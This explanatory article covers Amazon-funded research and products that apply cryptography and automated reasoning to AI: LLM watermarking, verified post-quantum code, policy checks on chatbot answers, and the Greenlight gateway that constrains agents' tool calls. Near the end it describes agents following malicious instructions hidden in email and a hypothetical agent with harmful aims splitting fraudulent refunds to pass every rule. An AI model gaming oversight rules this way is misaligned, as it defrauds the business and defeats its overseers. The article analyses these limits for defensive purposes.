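Zhengzhong Jin of Northeastern University and Jiaheng Zhang of the National University of Singapore share an award for watermarking language models with pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. A language model chooses each word at random from a list of likely ones. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, the watermarking software labels them 0 and 1 and picks the one that matches the next bit of a secret code. The bits look random to anyone without the key, so the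 watermark doesn't noticeably change the writing.

To detect the watermark, the key's owner reads the bits back from the text and checks them against secret conditions set by the key. One condition might be that bits 4, 19 and 57 contain an even number of ones. Ordinary text would satisfy about half of these conditions by chance. If edits to a watermarked text change 10% of its bits, about 76% of conditions on three bits still hold. With 1,000 roughly independent conditions, around 756 would hold instead of 500, too many to be explained by chance.

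A watermark depends on the model having a choice of words, so short factual answers are hard to watermark. A thorough rewrite by another model can destroy the watermark, and people who run an open model themselves can leave it out. So the absence of a watermark proves very little, although finding one is good evidence that a particular model wrote the text.

Yael Kalai of MIT won an award for "Enhancing AI Safety Using Cryptography", a title too broad to show what the project involves. Kalai is known for research on proofs that let a weak computer check the work of a powerful one. Such a proof could show that a company answered a question with the model it had promised to use, without revealing the model, but it wouldn't show that the model was safe. The project may be about something else.

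Yevgeniy Dodis of New York University won an award for "Machine Unlearning and Computational Assumptions for AI". Machine unlearning means removing the influence of certain data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for instance after a person withdraws consent. A cryptographer could define success strictly, as producing a model that no practical test can distinguish from one that never saw the data. Computational assumptions, on which most cryptography depends, are beliefs that certain problems take too long to solve. The title doesn't make clear how Dodis will connect them to unlearning.

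### Verified code and post-quantum cryptography

Amazon asked for proofs that cryptographic code has no timing side channels, which leak secrets through the time the code takes to run. For example, if a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters and stops at the first mistake, an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 209 billion. Amazon also asked for proofs that code optimised for speed still does the same thing as the original.

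Daniel J. Bernstein of the University of Illinois at Chicago won a 2025 award for "Formally verified symmetric cryptography", the kind in which both sides share one key. Douglas Stebila of the University of Waterloo won one for "FantASM: Fast, Auditable, and Neat Assembly". Assembly language gives programmers direct control over the processor's instructions. Cryptographers use it for speed and to keep compilers from introducing delays, but it is hard to read and easy to get wrong. Hamed Nemati and Karl Palmskog's 2024 project deals with the finished machine code, so that users don't have to trust the compiler.

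Amazon also does this work itself. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes a verified open-source implementation of ML-KEM. The US standards institute NIST published ML-KEM in 2024 as a method for agreeing on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in wide use today, and an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. AWS is therefore replacing today's public-key methods in phases, starting with systems that communicate over the internet.

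AI has made the replacement more urgent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Newer schemes can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. Verified code would not have helped, because the flaw was in the design.

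Three of the 2025 awards are for post-quantum research. Mark Zhandry of Stanford won one for algorithms, and Xiao Wang of Northwestern University won one for a range of primitives from signatures to garbling, a technique for secure computation. Sri AravindaKrishnan Thyagarajan of the University of Sydney won the third for threshold signatures, in which several machines hold shares of a signing key. If any three of five machines can sign together, a thief who breaks into two can't forge a signature, and the owner can still sign after losing two. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT questioned the quantum threat in the title of a 2024 award, "Can Quantum Computers (Really) Factor?"

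## How does Amazon connect this research to trustworthy AI, and what can a proof guarantee?

Amazon now presents automated reasoning as a reason to trust AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The logic has changed little since Amazon applied it to cloud settings, but Amazon promises much more from it.

### From "provable security" to "provable trust"

"Provable security" was about narrow questions, such as whether an outsider could reach a customer's storage. In an earlier article, AWS gave three examples of products built on automated reasoning: a feature that blocks public access to storage, a tool that traces which machines can reach one another, and IAM Access Analyzer.

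The wording began to change in December 2024, when AWS announced Automated Reasoning checks for language models' answers (AIwire, *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems*, 2024). Swami Sivasubramanian, a senior Amazon executive, called the checks "a new milestone in AI safety", according to an article on the website of Kognitos, a software company. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* later reported that Byron Cook and a colleague were most excited about Lean's promise for "agentic safety". In December 2026, *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) summed up the company's message as "provable trust".

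In Knight (2026), *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, says the rules that matter most to customers are still about who can reach their data. "This agent is trustworthy" is too vague to be a specification, so Amazon has to translate it into rules as exact as those about data access.

### Cook's argument

Cook made the case in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, a conversation with Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, published on All Things Distributed in February 2026. The conversation begins with the claim that a lack of trust often keeps companies from using AI agents. Cook asks whether people would let an agent move money in and out of their bank accounts, or rely on a chatbot's advice about zoning. Customers want agents because they could replace slow procedures, such as queueing at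 a city's buildings department. But an agent that serves a whole city can repeat the same mistake throughout it.

Cook then argues that people can define good and bad behaviour in a specification, often one about the order of events. The example is a rule requiring that calls to two procedures, *p* and *q*, strictly alternate. If *p* is "get approval" and *q* is "send a payment", the sequence *p, q, p, q* obeys the rule, but *p, q, q* breaks it because nobody approved the second payment. Automated reasoning can then check a system against the rule.

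The last premise is that proof tools are powerful but difficult to use, and language models can now help people operate them, partly because developers train the models on the tools' output. Cook concludes that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical tools, is "the only way to deliver that much-needed trust".

Cook's examples of what to prove include that a bank's agents never pass information between its consumer and investment wings, and that a faster version of a cryptographic procedure does the same thing as the original. The zoning chatbot is a harder case because the rules may be unclear. Cook admits that groups of people find it hard to agree on what rules mean, and that Amazon had this trouble with its own access policies.

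"Only" also seems too strong. People trust medicines because of clinical trials, and pilots because of training and a record of safe flights. Proof's advantage over this kind of evidence matters most when an attacker is looking for a case that nobody tested.

### Checking a refund promise

Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI models that run on AWS. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, describe the method as translating business policies into formal logic and checking a model's output against them. A language model does the translating and a solver does the checking.

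Suppose a shop's policy is "refund if returned within 30 days and unopened". A customer wants to return an opened item on day 20, and the shop's chatbot promises a refund. A good translation of the policy is

refund ⟺ (days ≤ 30 **and not** opened)

where ⟺ means that the two sides are both true or both false. The chatbot's answer becomes days = 20, opened = true, refund = true. The right side is false because the item is opened, so "refund" must be false too. The answer contradicts the policy, and the check catches it.

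Now suppose that the language model loses the word "unopened" when it translates the policy:

refund ⟺ (days ≤ 30)

Twenty is less than 30, so the refund follows from the rule and the promise passes the check. The solver's proof is correct, but the rule doesn't match the shop's actual policy, so the same promise will pass for every opened item returned in time.

Even the word "if" can cause trouble. Read literally, the shop's sentence says when it will pay and doesn't say when it will refuse. A literal translation would use a one-way arrow:

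(days ≤ 30 **and not** opened) ⟹ refund

This rule neither requires nor forbids a refund for the opened item, so the solver can't show that the promise is wrong. Most people would read the policy's "if" as "only if" without noticing.

Cook gives a best-case figure, saying that the checks "can verify accuracy by up to 99%", but doesn't define accuracy or name any data. The figure may refer to a result like the one in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers on this kind of system. The paper reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that the system almost never approved a statement that didn't follow from the policy. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 unsupported answers would get through. Soundness doesn't measure how many supported answers the system approves, so a check that rejected everything would score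 100%.

### Greenlight: checking what an agent does

An AI agent can mislead a customer with a wrong answer, and it can also act on that answer, for example by issuing a refund. Amazon released a preview of AWS Greenlight in December 2026. It checks an agent's tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as send an email or make a payment.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used to argue for the product. Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate that repeats its loop 1,000 times succeeds about 35% of the time. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8%, if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.

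Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how the service works:

1. Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination until the team allows it.
2. A language model drafts rules from materials that the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
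4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to approve it.
5. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks each call against the approved rules and blocks any violation. The agent can't change or bypass the rules.

AWS already had a product that enforced rules outside the agent. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes analyst Frank Dickson on what Greenlight adds. Before a rule takes effect, a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools. Rules can also depend on what has already happened in a task, and the service looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent may need to read customer files and email people outside the company. A rule about order, the kind Cook had in mind, could allow outside email only until the agent opens a customer file.

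*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes an AWS director as saying that the service gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is plausible for an exact rule when every call passes through the gateway, but perfect enforcement would not raise Garman's 37% to 100%. An agent can book a permitted flight to the wrong city without breaking a rule, and an agent whose call the gateway blocks may never finish its task.

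### Project C2: looking for rare bugs

AWS announced Project C2, short for Project Code Confidence, on November 30, 2026, and opened it to a limited number of customers. It looks for bugs that appear only when events happen in certain orders. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of Paxos, a protocol that helps several computers agree on a value. The events in one round between three machines can happen in more than 90,000 orders, and lost or repeated messages add more.

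The tool reads a program and its documentation to infer what the program should do, then tries to prove that the program does it, using software such as Lean. If the proof fails, either the tool inferred the wrong behavior or the program has a bug. If the inference was wrong, the tool revises it. If there is a bug, the tool writes a test that reproduces it in the real program, rates its severity, and develops a fix.

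AWS found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, about 36 per project, and shared fixes with the maintainers. It has also run the tool on hundreds of codebases and found similar bugs in nearly all of them. Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, describes some of the open-source findings:

- A library for measuring the performance of Rust programs had nine bugs in how it handled threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One could crash the thread that reports the measurements and lead to lost data.
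- A widely used database could fail to save data to disk and set an error flag. A background retry could then clear the flag although the earlier data might still be unsaved. The database would accept new writes, and a reboot could lose data.
- In a storage system spread over several machines, a server that had lost its role as leader could keep acting on outdated information. A company that expected one payment processor could end up with two, and charge customers twice.

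According to KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects*, AWS has not said how many of the 800 bugs the maintainers confirmed or how often the tool raises false alarms. The reproducing tests are reassuring, because a test that makes the real program lose data is good evidence of a bug, however the tool found it. A clean result would be weaker evidence, because the tool has to guess what the programmers intended and could revise its guess until it matched faulty code.

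The public announcements don't link the checks, Greenlight or Project C2 to ARA-funded work. The nearest connection is Mallob, a solver that runs on many machines, which Cook praised as one of the most promising developments in AI reliability. Its developer, Dominik Schreiber, won a fall 2025 award. But Mallob is older than the award, and Cook doesn't say that any of the three products uses it.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

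An AWS scientist wrote in Fortune (2025) that automated reasoning establishes what follows "from axiomatically defined policies". The proof therefore depends on the policies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Cook and Kathleen Fisher of the research organisation RAND similarly describe security guarantees as a combination of assumptions, specifications and proofs.

**Translation.** The lost "unopened" is a translation error. Cook calls autoformalisation one of the field's biggest challenges and says that Amazon is "improving rapidly". The Amazon researchers' 2025 paper has a more concrete answer, which is to translate the same text several times and check that the results are logically equivalent. That would catch the error if only one translation dropped the word, but it would miss a mistake repeated in every translation, which an ambiguous "if" could easily cause.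 People can also review the translated policy, although they may make the same mistake.

**Omissions.** A perfect translation doesn't help if the policy omits something important. The shop's rule doesn't mention faulty goods, and a customer usually has to open the box to find out that a kettle doesn't work. In many countries the law entitles that customer to a remedy, but the check would help the shop refuse it. Greenlight denies access by default, which helps when the team has forgotten a tool but not when it has approved a tool without writing a necessary condition. The preview of blocked calls may reveal the omission if the records include a faulty kettle.

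Frank Dickson, an analyst, says in the CBINEWS article that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Some instructions may never become exact rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the article, says a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

A proof can rely on false facts. The shop's database may list an item as unopened because a warehouse worker didn't notice that the customer had resealed it. Greenlight has the same weakness, because its analysis assumes that tools return accurate information. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the error lies outside the proof. The permission analysis also covers only the gateway that the customer names, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one. Amazon states these assumptions in its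 documentation. Dickson praises it for doing so and advises customers to check each assumption themselves.

Shawn Bice, who runs AI services at AWS, gave the example of an airline with 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and, according to Faye, proved that it holds. Such a proof can only cover what the agent does, for instance that it never gives up a passenger's old seat before confirming a new one, so a snowstorm could still strand passengers.

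### The dispute over proofs and AI safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control AI much more capable than people, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. An untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, simple checker could reject the program if the proof failed.

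*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes the three components such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, which is more realistic than certainty in most settings.

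Andrew Dickson (not the analyst quoted above) replied to this line of research in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, for example, researchers would need a model of its effects on the human body, which nobody has. They would also need precise data about a system's initial conditions, and inspectors to confirm that a machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, since an AI able to model the world that well might already be dangerous.

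AI has since greatly weakened a different objection, that proofs take too much work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that AI can write the proofs while a simple program checks them. It doesn't answer Andrew Dickson's main objection, because a library's code and the processor's instructions define quite exactly what the library does, and no such definition exists for a virus in a human body.

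Amazon's products mostly use proofs for problems that suit them. A tool call has a name, fields and values, which a solver can handle much more easily than biology. The proofs are also about the agent's actions, so Greenlight doesn't need information about the neural network. The gateway blocks a forbidden payment whether the agent makes a mistake, follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or has a harmful aim of its own. This is a strength because nobody can reliably determine a network's aims from its billions of numerical weights.

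But an agent with harmful aims could do a lot of damage within the rules. If the shop allows refunds of up to $100 without approval, the agent could send an accomplice 1,000 refunds of $99, totaling $99,000, and every call would pass. A limit on the daily total would stop this, but someone would have to think of adding it beforehand.

Proving something about a model's aims would require an exact definition, in terms of the network's weights, of a statement such as "this model is not trying to deceive its users", and nobody has such a definition. Researchers have proved simpler facts about small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that networks of 300 neurons give aircraft on avoiding collisions in certain situations. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid the problem by converting what a network has learned into ordinary code, which people could verify and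 run instead of the network, but nobody has yet done this for a large language model.
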